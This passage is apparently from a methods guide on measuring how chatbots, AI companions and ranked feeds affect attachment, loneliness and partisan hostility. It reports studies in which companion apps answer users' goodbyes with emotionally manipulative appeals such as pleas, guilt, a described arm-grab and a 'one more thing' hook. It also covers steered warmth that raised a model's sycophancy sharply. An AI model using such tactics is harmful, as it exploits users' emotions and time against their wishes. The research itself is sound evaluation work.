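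The scores also don't separate partisan aversion from some people's dislike of talking to any stranger about immigration, because no group was offered a human partner from their own party. The scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the strength of people's partisanship, according to the appendix, which is a reason to doubt how much of the aversion was partisan. An evaluator using this task to test a chatbot should add a partner from the participant's own party and see whether the chatbot changes the difference between the two scores.

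### Choosing a real conversation

In another experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues used a simpler choice to test whether a chatbot could change behaviour. They randomly assigned 1,069 Democrats and Republicans to talk for five minutes, either about immigration with a chatbot that represented the other party or about cats and dogs with the pet chatbot. Everyone then chose between three minutes of conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of reflection on death, and had to do what they chose. The conversation was the choice of 67% of those who had talked with the partisan chatbot and 61% of those who had talked about pets. Those percentages give an odds ratio of:

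(0.67 / 0.33) / (0.61 / 0.39) ≈ 1.30

The published odds ratio is 1.33 (95% interval 1.04 to 1.71), from a model that adjusts for party and strength of partisanship. Most of the difference comes from rounding rather than the adjustment, because neither factor was strongly related to the choice. The model's coefficients imply shares of about 67.2% and 60.6%, which give 1.33 without any adjustment. The interval corresponds to an increase of about 1 to 12 percentage points.

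This result is harder to dismiss as politeness than a thermometer rating, because participants had to go through with their choice. About one more person chose to meet an opponent for every 16 who talked with the partisan chatbot. This could have happened even if participants disliked opponents as much as before. They had just practised discussing immigration, which may have made a second discussion seem easier. Automated scoring of the transcripts also rated the partisan chatbots in this experiment friendlier than the pet chatbot, so they may have left people more willing to talk with anyone. Lira Luttges and colleagues do not report thermometer ratings for this experiment, so readers cannot check whether the people who warmed most to opponents were the ones who chose to meet one.

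The size of the shift also depends on the alternative offered. If the alternative had been three minutes of a pleasant game, far fewer people in either group might have chosen the conversation. And people chose right after the chat, so their choice does not show whether they would seek out opponents a week later.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Suppose a chatbot makes people rate Republicans 8 degrees warmer but has no detectable effect on how many agree to talk with one. It would be tempting to conclude that the ratings were insincere, but the study may have been too small to detect a change in behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 61% to 67%, researchers need about:

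7.84 × (0.61 × 0.39 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.06² ≈ 1,000 people per group

(The 7.84 comes from the 80% chance and the usual 5% significance threshold.) Detecting a thermometer effect of d = 0.46, which the same team found after a five-minute chat, takes only about 75 people per group. With around 535 per group, the experiment on real conversations had little better than an even chance of detecting a six-point effect. Effects on rare behaviour, such as the email sign-ups to help immigrants in the study by Jeboda and colleagues, are even harder to detect.

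If the study was large enough to rule out a meaningful change in behaviour, the evaluator should report that people gave warmer ratings but did not act differently. Demand effects may be the reason, and randomly telling people to expect warmer or colder ratings, as described earlier, would show how large those effects could be. The warmth may also be real but too weak to overcome shyness or a lack of time.

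More people may also choose the conversation while their ratings stay the same. Some who rated Republicans at 0 may dislike them less but still rate them 0. The voter might keep her rating low out of loyalty to Democrats while treating the Republicans she meets better. Or the chatbot may have made her more sociable in general, so the choice should include a partner from her own party.

Evaluators should decide which outcome answers their question before collecting data. If they are worried that an AI system will make people refuse to work with each other, the primary outcome should be behaviour, and a choice of work partner is a better test than a gift of money. For a companion app, the relevant behaviour might be staying in the chat after saying goodbye. If they are worried that people will come to hate each other, the primary outcome should be the self-reported rating, because someone can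 feel hatred and still be civil to a colleague. In either case, evaluators should collect both measures from the same people and randomise the order, because someone who has just rated Republicans warmly may feel obliged to agree to meet one.

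## Following users of AI companions over weeks

Surveying people after only one conversation with an AI companion can overestimate how appealing they will find it a month later and underestimate how attached they will be. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people who talked with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, people who used a warm, sociable version rated it as more engaging than others rated a cold, formal version, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about their conversations ending.

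These outcomes change at different speeds. A chatbot's novelty makes it appealing at first, but that appeal wears off. Mood can rise within minutes of a chat and fall within the hour. Attachment usually needs repeated contact, and loneliness or depression may take weeks to change. A single session can therefore measure little beyond first impressions and a brief lift in mood.

### What to ask, and how often

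Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Their conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes. The researchers repeated a question more often if its answer was likely to change quickly.

| When | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| Before and after each chat | How pleasant and how activated they felt (only people assigned to emotional topics) |
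| After each chat | How likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was |
| Every Friday | Attachment to the AI, whether it was more like a tool or a friend, and closeness to it on the overlapping circles |
| Start and end of the month | Wellbeing, depression and anxiety, loneliness, social connectedness, and how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future |
| End of the month only | Beliefs about AI consciousness, and a choice of whether to say goodbye to the AI |

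The Friday questions covered four aspects of attachment, all rated from 0 to 100:

- **Separation distress:** sadness that their chats with the AI were "finished this week".
- **Perceived understanding:** feeling connected to the AI, and feeling that it understood them and was aware of what they thought or felt.
- **Reliance:** wishing they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and using its information or advice.
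- **Self-disclosure:** feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts with it.

This is a good template for other trials, with two changes. Researchers should ask all participants to rate their mood, whatever they talk about, and should also prompt them for ratings at random times during the day to see whether any improvement after chatting carries over into the rest of the week.

Of the 2,028 people, 1,996 had at least one session and 1,820 of those finished the month. Dropout did not differ between conditions. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session, and 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two are weaker than comparisons within either one.

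### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues needed chatbots that differed only in what they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot shows personality, humour and simulated emotion, may claim experiences it never had, and signals interest in a continuing bond with the user.

To vary this, the researchers adjusted the inside of a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant. They then trained an extra list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers at one middle layer made warm replies more likely, while subtracting it made distant replies more likely:

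adjusted numbers = model's own numbers + λ × steering vector

The trial used five values of the multiplier λ: −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 and 1 (most relationship-seeking). In a preliminary test with 297 people, replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

It would have been simpler to instruct a chatbot to be warm or cold, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. In simulated conversations, a user asked the AI partway through to change its style. Models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. (This test used stronger settings than the trial did.)

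Turning the dial from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5 also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.9% to 88.6%. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to flattery. Evaluators who adjust a model this way should measure and report the side effects, as Kirk and colleagues did.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy, and to use an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

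### Appeal and mood

The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two cold ones, in points out of 100. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40\* |
| Likeable | +5.44\* |
| Helpful | +0.22 |
| Pleasant mood after a chat | +2.53\* |
| Separation distress | +6.04\* |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34\* |
| Reliance | +2.71\* |
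| Self-disclosure | +2.47\* |
| AI seen as a friend more than a tool | +14.48\* |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.83\* |

These are averages over the month, except for the last row, which comes from the end of it. The difference in how engaging people found the AI shrank from two directions. Ratings of the relationship-seeking AI fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19. There are 19 steps between the first session and the twentieth, so:

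11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4

Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like the cold version. A company that chose between the two after a single session would have overestimated how much people preferred the warm one.

People's mood was 2.53 points higher (95% interval 1.37 to 3.69) after talking with a relationship-seeking AI than after talking with a cold one, adjusting for their mood beforehand. This difference does not measure how much mood rose during a chat. Because people were randomly assigned to an AI, regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation.

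The benefit also seems to have faded. Mood after chats with the relationship-seeking AI fell by 0.12 points per session, compared with 0.04 for the cold AI. If both trends were linear, the difference in mood would have shrunk from about 3.3 points to 1.8 over the month. Only the decline for the relationship-seeking AI was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two rates differ.

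### Growing attachment

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points per week across all settings, and faster the more relationship-seeking the AI was. Most of the increase came in the last week, when "finished this week" in the statement meant the end of daily access instead of a break until Monday. The rise may therefore reflect a reaction to losing the AI rather than a gradually deepening bond.

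Evaluators could separate these explanations by randomly choosing when each person's access ends. If people who lose the AI after four weeks are more distressed than people who lose it after one, the extra three weeks probably increased their attachment.

Perceived understanding, however, fell by 1.70 points per week. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with good human relationships, in which excitement may fade but closeness grows.

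Attachment and appeal were highest at a moderate setting, λ = 0.5. People liked the most relationship-seeking setting less, perhaps because they were put off by so much emotion from a machine. A trial that compared only the lowest and highest settings would have underestimated how attached people could become, so evaluators should include at least one moderate setting.

### Wanting without liking

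Addiction researchers distinguish between liking an experience (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it). The two usually go together, but someone may keep reaching for a phone in the evening while enjoying it less and less.

Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in individual participants by estimating whether each person's liking (ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was) and wanting (separation distress) rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency.

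The odds of showing this last pattern were 1.28 times as high with relationship-seeking AI as with cold AI. An odds ratio is hard to picture, so Kirk and colleagues converted it into a "number needed to harm", the number of people who would have to use the warmer AI for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with relationship-seeking AI − risk with cold AI)

The conversion needs a starting risk, because the same odds ratio adds few cases when a problem is rare and more when it is common. The published results imply a risk of about 20.7% with cold AI. The calculation then has four steps:

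1. Odds with cold AI: 0.207 / 0.793 ≈ 0.261
2. Odds with relationship-seeking AI: 1.28 × 0.261 ≈ 0.334
3. Risk with relationship-seeking AI: 0.334 / 1.334 ≈ 0.250
4. Number needed to harm: 1 / (0.250 − 0.207) ≈ 23

For every 23 people given the relationship-seeking AI instead of the cold one, about one more would show the pattern. The figure was one more for every 11 people when the researchers compared those who discussed emotions with a relationship-seeking AI to those who discussed policy with a cold one.

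The one in 23 figure is not a rate of addiction, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend, not its size. A person whose liking fell slightly and whose distress rose slightly counts the same as someone who was miserable without the AI. The rise in distress in the last week also makes people more likely to be classified in the "wanting" categories. The researchers tested only for an increase in risk and got a p-value of 0.025. A conventional test for a change in either direction would give about 0.05, which is the usual threshold.

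### The choice to say goodbye

To check the questionnaire answers, Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, they told participants that the AI's servers would be shut down. Participants could either finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, for the same pay.

Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying goodbye, which suggests that the choice reflects attachment. Some may just have been polite. Comparing them with people who had only one session gives a rough check on this, and the odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "twice as likely", which treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 44% said goodbye after a month, an odds ratio of 2.02 implies that about 28% did after one session,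 so people were about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye after a month.

People's choice to say goodbye did not differ detectably between relationship-seeking and cold AI, although separation distress did. People were most likely to say goodbye at the moderate setting, but many also did at the coldest. Their reasons may have differed, since 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest AI felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. Asking people why they said goodbye would help distinguish sadness from courtesy or curiosity.

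### Wellbeing after a month

At the start and end of the month, participants completed the WHO-5 wellbeing scale and short questionnaires on depression and anxiety, loneliness, and contact with family and friends. The answers overlapped so much that Kirk and colleagues combined them into two scores, emotional health and social health.

Relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference between the groups was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects. However, both groups used an AI every weekday, so the comparison could not have detected a benefit or harm that came equally from warm and cold AI.

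After a month of emotional conversations, people's emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session. People who discussed policy for a month did slightly better than the one-session group, by 0.09 standard deviations, although this estimate is so close to the bottom of the published interval (0.08 to 0.25) that one of the numbers may be a misprint. Within the month-long study, participants were randomly assigned a topic, and emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower with emotional topics than with policy, a very small difference. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations are a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

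### Rating 100 models

Kirk and colleagues compared the dial's settings with commercial products by collecting replies to 100 prompts from each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The language model GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Average scores rose by 0.95 points per year (interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model from 2025 scored about as high as the steered Llama would at λ = 0.28, fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

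The ratings are good evidence that the style of AI replies changed, but they do not measure how users respond, and neither do OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance. The ratings also covered single replies, not relationships that develop over weeks.

### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. All nine resulting groups used the chatbot.

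They measured four outcomes with questionnaires:

- loneliness, using the eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale
- contact with real people, using the Lubben Social Network Scale, which asks about family and friends
- emotional dependence on the AI, using questions adapted from research on dependence between people
- problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control or that disrupts their life

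The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported that voice chatbots seemed to help with loneliness at first but lost this advantage with heavy use. The revised abstract withdraws that conclusion and reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

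The researchers randomly assigned the type of voice and conversation, but not the amount of use beyond the daily minimum. People who used ChatGPT more may have differed from the others in many ways, so the last result doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely.

Suppose the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Half the participants have an ordinary month, chat for 5 minutes a day and finish with a loneliness score of 16. The other half go through a break-up or an illness in the second week, chat for 15 minutes a day and finish at 22. The heavy users end up 6 points lonelier because of the break-up or illness. Adjusting for starting scores would not remove the difference, because both halves started with the same scores.

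Some direct evidence suggests that chatbot use and emotional isolation may influence each other. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who used chatbots more tended to be more emotionally isolated later, and people who were more isolated tended to use chatbots more later, though both links were small. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, warned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both the isolation and the chatbot use.

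To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers have to influence how much people use the chatbot. They could offer a randomly chosen half of its users a daily limit of 10 minutes, then compare everyone offered the limit with everyone else. Comparing only the people who kept to the limit would again mix the effect of use with existing differences between users, because those people may be the ones who found it easiest to stop.

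### Comparing a companion with something else

Comparing chatbot users with people who don't use one can show whether chatbot use helps or harms people overall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and averaged 6.6 days a week. The analysis covered the 155 who finished.

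Participants completed the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale and an 18-item scale of social health at the start and on days 7, 14 and 21. The two groups did not differ significantly on either scale, and they gave similar answers when asked how their daily task had affected their relationships and dealings with other people. With about 78 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was at least 0.45, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

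Replika users did differ on one outcome, reporting a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to on days 7 and 14, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Surveys given only at the start and end would have missed it, though with so many comparisons the difference might also be due to chance.

The trial also shows why evaluators should not rely only on asking users whether a companion has helped them. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their social lives (a correlation of 0.71 on day 21), but seeing it as humanlike was not significantly related to their social health scores. These users may have noticed a benefit that the scale missed, or people who like a companion may credit it with improvements it did not cause.

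Comparing AI users with people who play word games rules out the effect of spending ten minutes a day typing on a screen. Comparing them with people who text another person is a stricter test. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal each day. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by around 9% in the first group and around 2% in the other two. Without the other groups, the researchers might have attributed the AI users' drop to the chatbot, even though the journal group had about the same drop.

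### Appeals when users try to leave

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues audited six apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers decided whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative.

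De Freitas and colleagues found manipulation in 59% of replies to goodbyes from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app. The widely quoted overall figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it would give 31%. They call these "real farewells", but a language model wrote the goodbyes. In three sets of conversations between people and chatbots, only 12% to 23% of the conversations contained a farewell.

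An audit can't show how the appeals affect users, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion based on GPT-4, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes, and the researchers recorded how long they stayed and how much they wrote.

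| Jessie's reply | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| A plea not to leave because it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| A demand for an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 |

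All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. The paper's claim that they increase engagement "up to 14×" must refer to the number of messages, since the largest increase in time was about sixfold. The increase in messages is so large partly because people who received an ordinary goodbye sent almost none.

Participants also rated how angry, guilty and curious Jessie's reply had made them, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Without these ratings, staying longer could be mistaken for affection. In a second experiment, the hint that there was more to say raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 without detectably changing expected enjoyment. It also worked about as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it did not require a long acquaintance.

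The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, while others were annoyed.

Time spent after a goodbye is therefore a good measure of whether a message delays someone, but a poor measure of attachment. It also differs from Kirk and colleagues' test, in which people spent extra time by choosing to say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues' participants left when the researchers told them to, so the results may not apply to someone who needs to catch a train.

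The most effective appeal also seemed to annoy people least. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. The plea and the arm-grabbing raised this rating by more than 20 points out of 100, but the hint did not raise it. An evaluator who looked only for complaints or cancelled subscriptions would have missed the tactic that delayed people the longest.

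### Newer scales of bonding

Several teams have recently written longer questionnaires about bonds with AI. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to an AI, then developed a scale and tested it with 673 Chinese users. Its 20 items cover four things:

- **Emotional realism**, or experiencing the AI as caring and sincere, even while knowing that it is a program.
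- **Separation anxiety**, or distress at losing the AI or its memory.
- **Emotional investment** in the relationship.
- **Romantic intimacy** with the AI.

This covers much more than a single question about sadness. But 45 of the 52 people interviewed were women, all were aged 35 or younger, and 35 of them described the AI as a romantic partner. Most people who confide in a general-purpose assistant will probably score near the bottom on romantic intimacy, so a total score could make a strong friendship look like a weak bond. Evaluators should report the four parts separately. A large survey of existing users also doesn't show whether the scale can detect a change over four weeks, so a pilot study should test this first.

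*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) uses a 12-item scale of machine companionship, developed by Jaime Banks, to study 467 people who talk with AI socially. Seven items cover whether the exchange is enriching and purposeful, and five cover feeling in tune with the AI. Because the researchers define machine companionship as a positive experience, the scale suits research on good relationships with AI but could miss someone who keeps returning to a chatbot they no longer enjoy.

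Sahandi and Banks also sorted users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Users in closer groups felt considerably more cared for and connected in their relationship with the AI, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. This is a reason not to assume that closeness to an AI cures loneliness, and an evaluator interested in both has to measure them separately.

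Research on addiction can help evaluators measure dependence. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, distinguish attachment from three signs of a harmful habit: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (they need more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal (they feel bad when it stops). Separation distress is closest to withdrawal. A person can be sad to lose a companion without thinking about it all day or needing ever longer chats, so evaluators should ask about all three signs.

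Hwang and colleagues also tested whether a new chatbot can stand in for someone's own companion. They had 110 companion users talk with a plain study chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' views of it had moved closer to their views of their own companions. This suggests that long enough controlled trials can reproduce some of what happens on commercial apps. It also means that experienced users bring expectations, so evaluators should ask about previous companion use before the trial and check whether it changes the results.

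### Adding questions about groups

None of these trials reports a measure of identification with a particular group or of hostility toward outsiders, though a few of their questions can seem to measure these. Kirk and colleagues used the overlapping circles, but the second circle stood for the AI. The Lubben scale measures contact with family and friends, not loyalty to a group. The social health scale in Guingrich and Graziano's trial comes closest, with the statement "I feel I belong in my community", but someone can feel they belong in a town without identifying with a party or disliking outsiders. De Freitas and colleagues measured anger, but not toward any group.

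A companion could therefore change the minimum-wage voter's politics without affecting any of these results. Suppose she talks with one every evening, and it responds sympathetically to her complaints about Republicans. After a month she might be no lonelier, mildly sad at the thought of losing it, and much colder toward Republicans.

Kirk and colleagues' design could detect this with a few more questions. Half of their participants spent the month discussing policy with an AI that argued for one side, and rated their support for the policy before and after each chat. Adding feeling thermometers for the policy's supporters and opponents at the start and end of the month would show whether a relationship-seeking AI changes feelings toward people more than a cold one does. Participants could also rate the solidarity statements for a group they belong to, which would test for in-group bonding.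 Both sets of questions should come before the attachment questions, so that sadness about losing the AI does not affect the answers.

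## Measuring the effect of AI-written posts and AI-ranked feeds

The minimum-wage voter knows when she is talking with a chatbot, but on X she may not know whether a person or a language model wrote a post. She might glance for two seconds at one calling Republicans heartless, which she did not ask to see, and then scroll on. She will probably have forgotten it by evening, but an algorithm may show her a dozen more like it the next day.

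People can't report this kind of exposure accurately. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, asked Americans who had written the political messages they had just read. Participants picked an AI language model about 22% of the time, and 25% of the time when humans had written every message. An evaluator therefore needs a record of what appeared on screen. The full procedure has four steps:

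1. Record what each person saw, usually with a browser extension that logs posts.
2. Classify the posts, for example as hostile to a party or written by AI.
3. Change the mix at random, so that some people see more or fewer posts of one kind.
4. Ask people how they feel, both while they scroll and after the study ends.

Classification errors matter more in a study that only counts posts than in an experiment that moves them. If a classifier misses half the hostile posts, a count would come to half the true number, but an experiment can still give a fair estimate of the effect of moving the posts the classifier does find.

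### The Facebook experiment of 2014

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an early and notorious week-long experiment on nearly 700,000 Facebook users. The researchers randomly held back posts containing positive words from some users' feeds and posts containing negative words from others'. Software then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts, but the researchers did not ask users how they felt.

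People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The largest effect was about d = 0.02, which only a very large sample could detect. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the affected group has about a 50.6% chance of scoring higher than someone from the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

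The researchers concluded that emotions spread through Facebook, but critics objected that word counts are a poor measure of emotion. A simple word counter treats "happy" as positive even in "I am not happy." Quan and colleagues tested a dictionary method and found that it matched people's own ratings only loosely. People may also match the tone of their feed without sharing the feeling, for example by holding back a complaint when everyone else is celebrating.

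The Facebook experiment drew more criticism over consent, because users had accepted the company's general data policy but nobody had asked them about this experiment. The journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which cited questions about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, avoided this problem by observing Twitter users for a week without changing their feeds and comparing the results with a statistical model of what would happen without contagion. This method is ethically safer but provides weaker evidence, because friends may post gloomy messages on the same day for the same reason, such as a lost match.

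### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of people who had consented and asked them how they felt. They published the experiment in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The figures here come from their 2024 version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

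The participants were 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. They installed a browser extension that rearranged their feed before they saw it, which added about three seconds when they first opened it. Software picked out the political posts, and a language model checked each one for eight features, including animosity toward a party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features for moving, referred to here as "hostile" posts.

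Each of the two experiments had a control group whose feeds stayed the same. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's political views, taken from other participants' feeds. The extension left all feeds unchanged for a three-day baseline, then rearranged the treatment group's feeds for seven days.

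During the baseline period, hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The extension cut participants' exposure to these posts by 91% in the first experiment and raised it by 23% in the second, compared with the control groups.

The researchers measured feelings during and after the experiment. Short surveys appeared in the feed, formatted as posts with a yellow background. Some asked how people felt about the other party "at the moment", and others asked about one unpleasant emotion (anger or sadness) and one pleasant one (calm or excitement). People answered on a slider from 0 to 100 with no starting position. After the experiment, another survey repeated the thermometer question and asked how often people had felt various emotions on social media during the past week.

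The table shows the difference between each treatment group and its control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome (0 to 100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Warmth toward the other party, afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
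| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

This is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. Removing them and adding them had opposite effects, which would be unlikely if the posts did nothing. Demand effects are also less of a worry than in the chatbot experiments, because 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension changing their experience. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. Both intervals for warmth measured afterwards come within 0.2 degrees of zero, so the lasting effects could be very small.

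In the first experiment, the extension placed a survey just after the position of a hostile post, so only people in the control group had just scrolled past that post. The five-point difference in anger therefore reflects an immediate reaction to the post rather than a change in mood over the day.

The final survey showed no significant effect on emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the effects were short-lived. That is likely, but the final survey also used a different question, about how often people had felt angry that week. Someone who was slightly angrier each time she opened X might still give the same answer.

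Participants rated only the other party on the thermometer, so the study did not measure whether they also felt differently about their own party or identified with it more. They used X on a computer, and the researchers required at least 5% of the posts in their feeds to be political, which excluded about a quarter of the people screened. Hostile posts may affect people less if they rarely see them.

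Researchers studying chatbots have mostly avoided testing whether a system can make people more hostile. The second experiment also helps to answer this question. The system made people about 2.5 degrees more hostile in a week, using posts that X was already showing to other people.

### Changing the whole feed

Piccardi and colleagues changed one part of the feed, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users in the United States to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows recent posts from accounts the user follows. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

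Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither affective polarization nor party identification changed significantly. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, chatbots changed warmth toward the parties but not positions on the issue.

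The null result for polarization does not contradict Piccardi's result. Switching to the algorithm changes many things, including which accounts people see and how much news reaches them. Gauthier and colleagues also found that it promoted conservative content and demoted traditional media. The effect of hostile posts could be hard to detect among these changes. To measure the effect of one kind of post, an evaluator should change the position of only those posts in the feed.

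Switching in the other direction, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, did not detectably change people's views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they continue to follow after turning it off. An evaluation that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger test with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. Their browser extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Chance assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

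- moving constructive posts up
- moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down
- replacing some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the parties
- replacing some political posts with ones likely to interest both sides
- adding news from credible sources

Across all five, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties was 1.5 degrees smaller than in the control group. People felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, which is a change in warmth toward the other party alone. The comparable figure from Stray's study is less than 1.5 degrees, because part of that change came from people feeling cooler toward their own party.

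The study found no effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. A feed can therefore improve one feeling while making another a little worse, and a study that used only a feeling thermometer would miss the second change.

There are reasons to be cautious about such a small result. The researchers had ten primary outcomes. If none had really changed and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test would be:

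1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The last survey also received only 3,739 responses, far fewer than the headline sample, although people dropped out at similar rates across the groups. The effect is probably real, though certainly small, because the estimates for all five rankings pointed toward less polarization and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect.

### Political messages written by AI

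Feed experiments mostly rearrange posts written by people. Most experiments on AI-written political messages measure only attitudes, even when group identity is central to the design.

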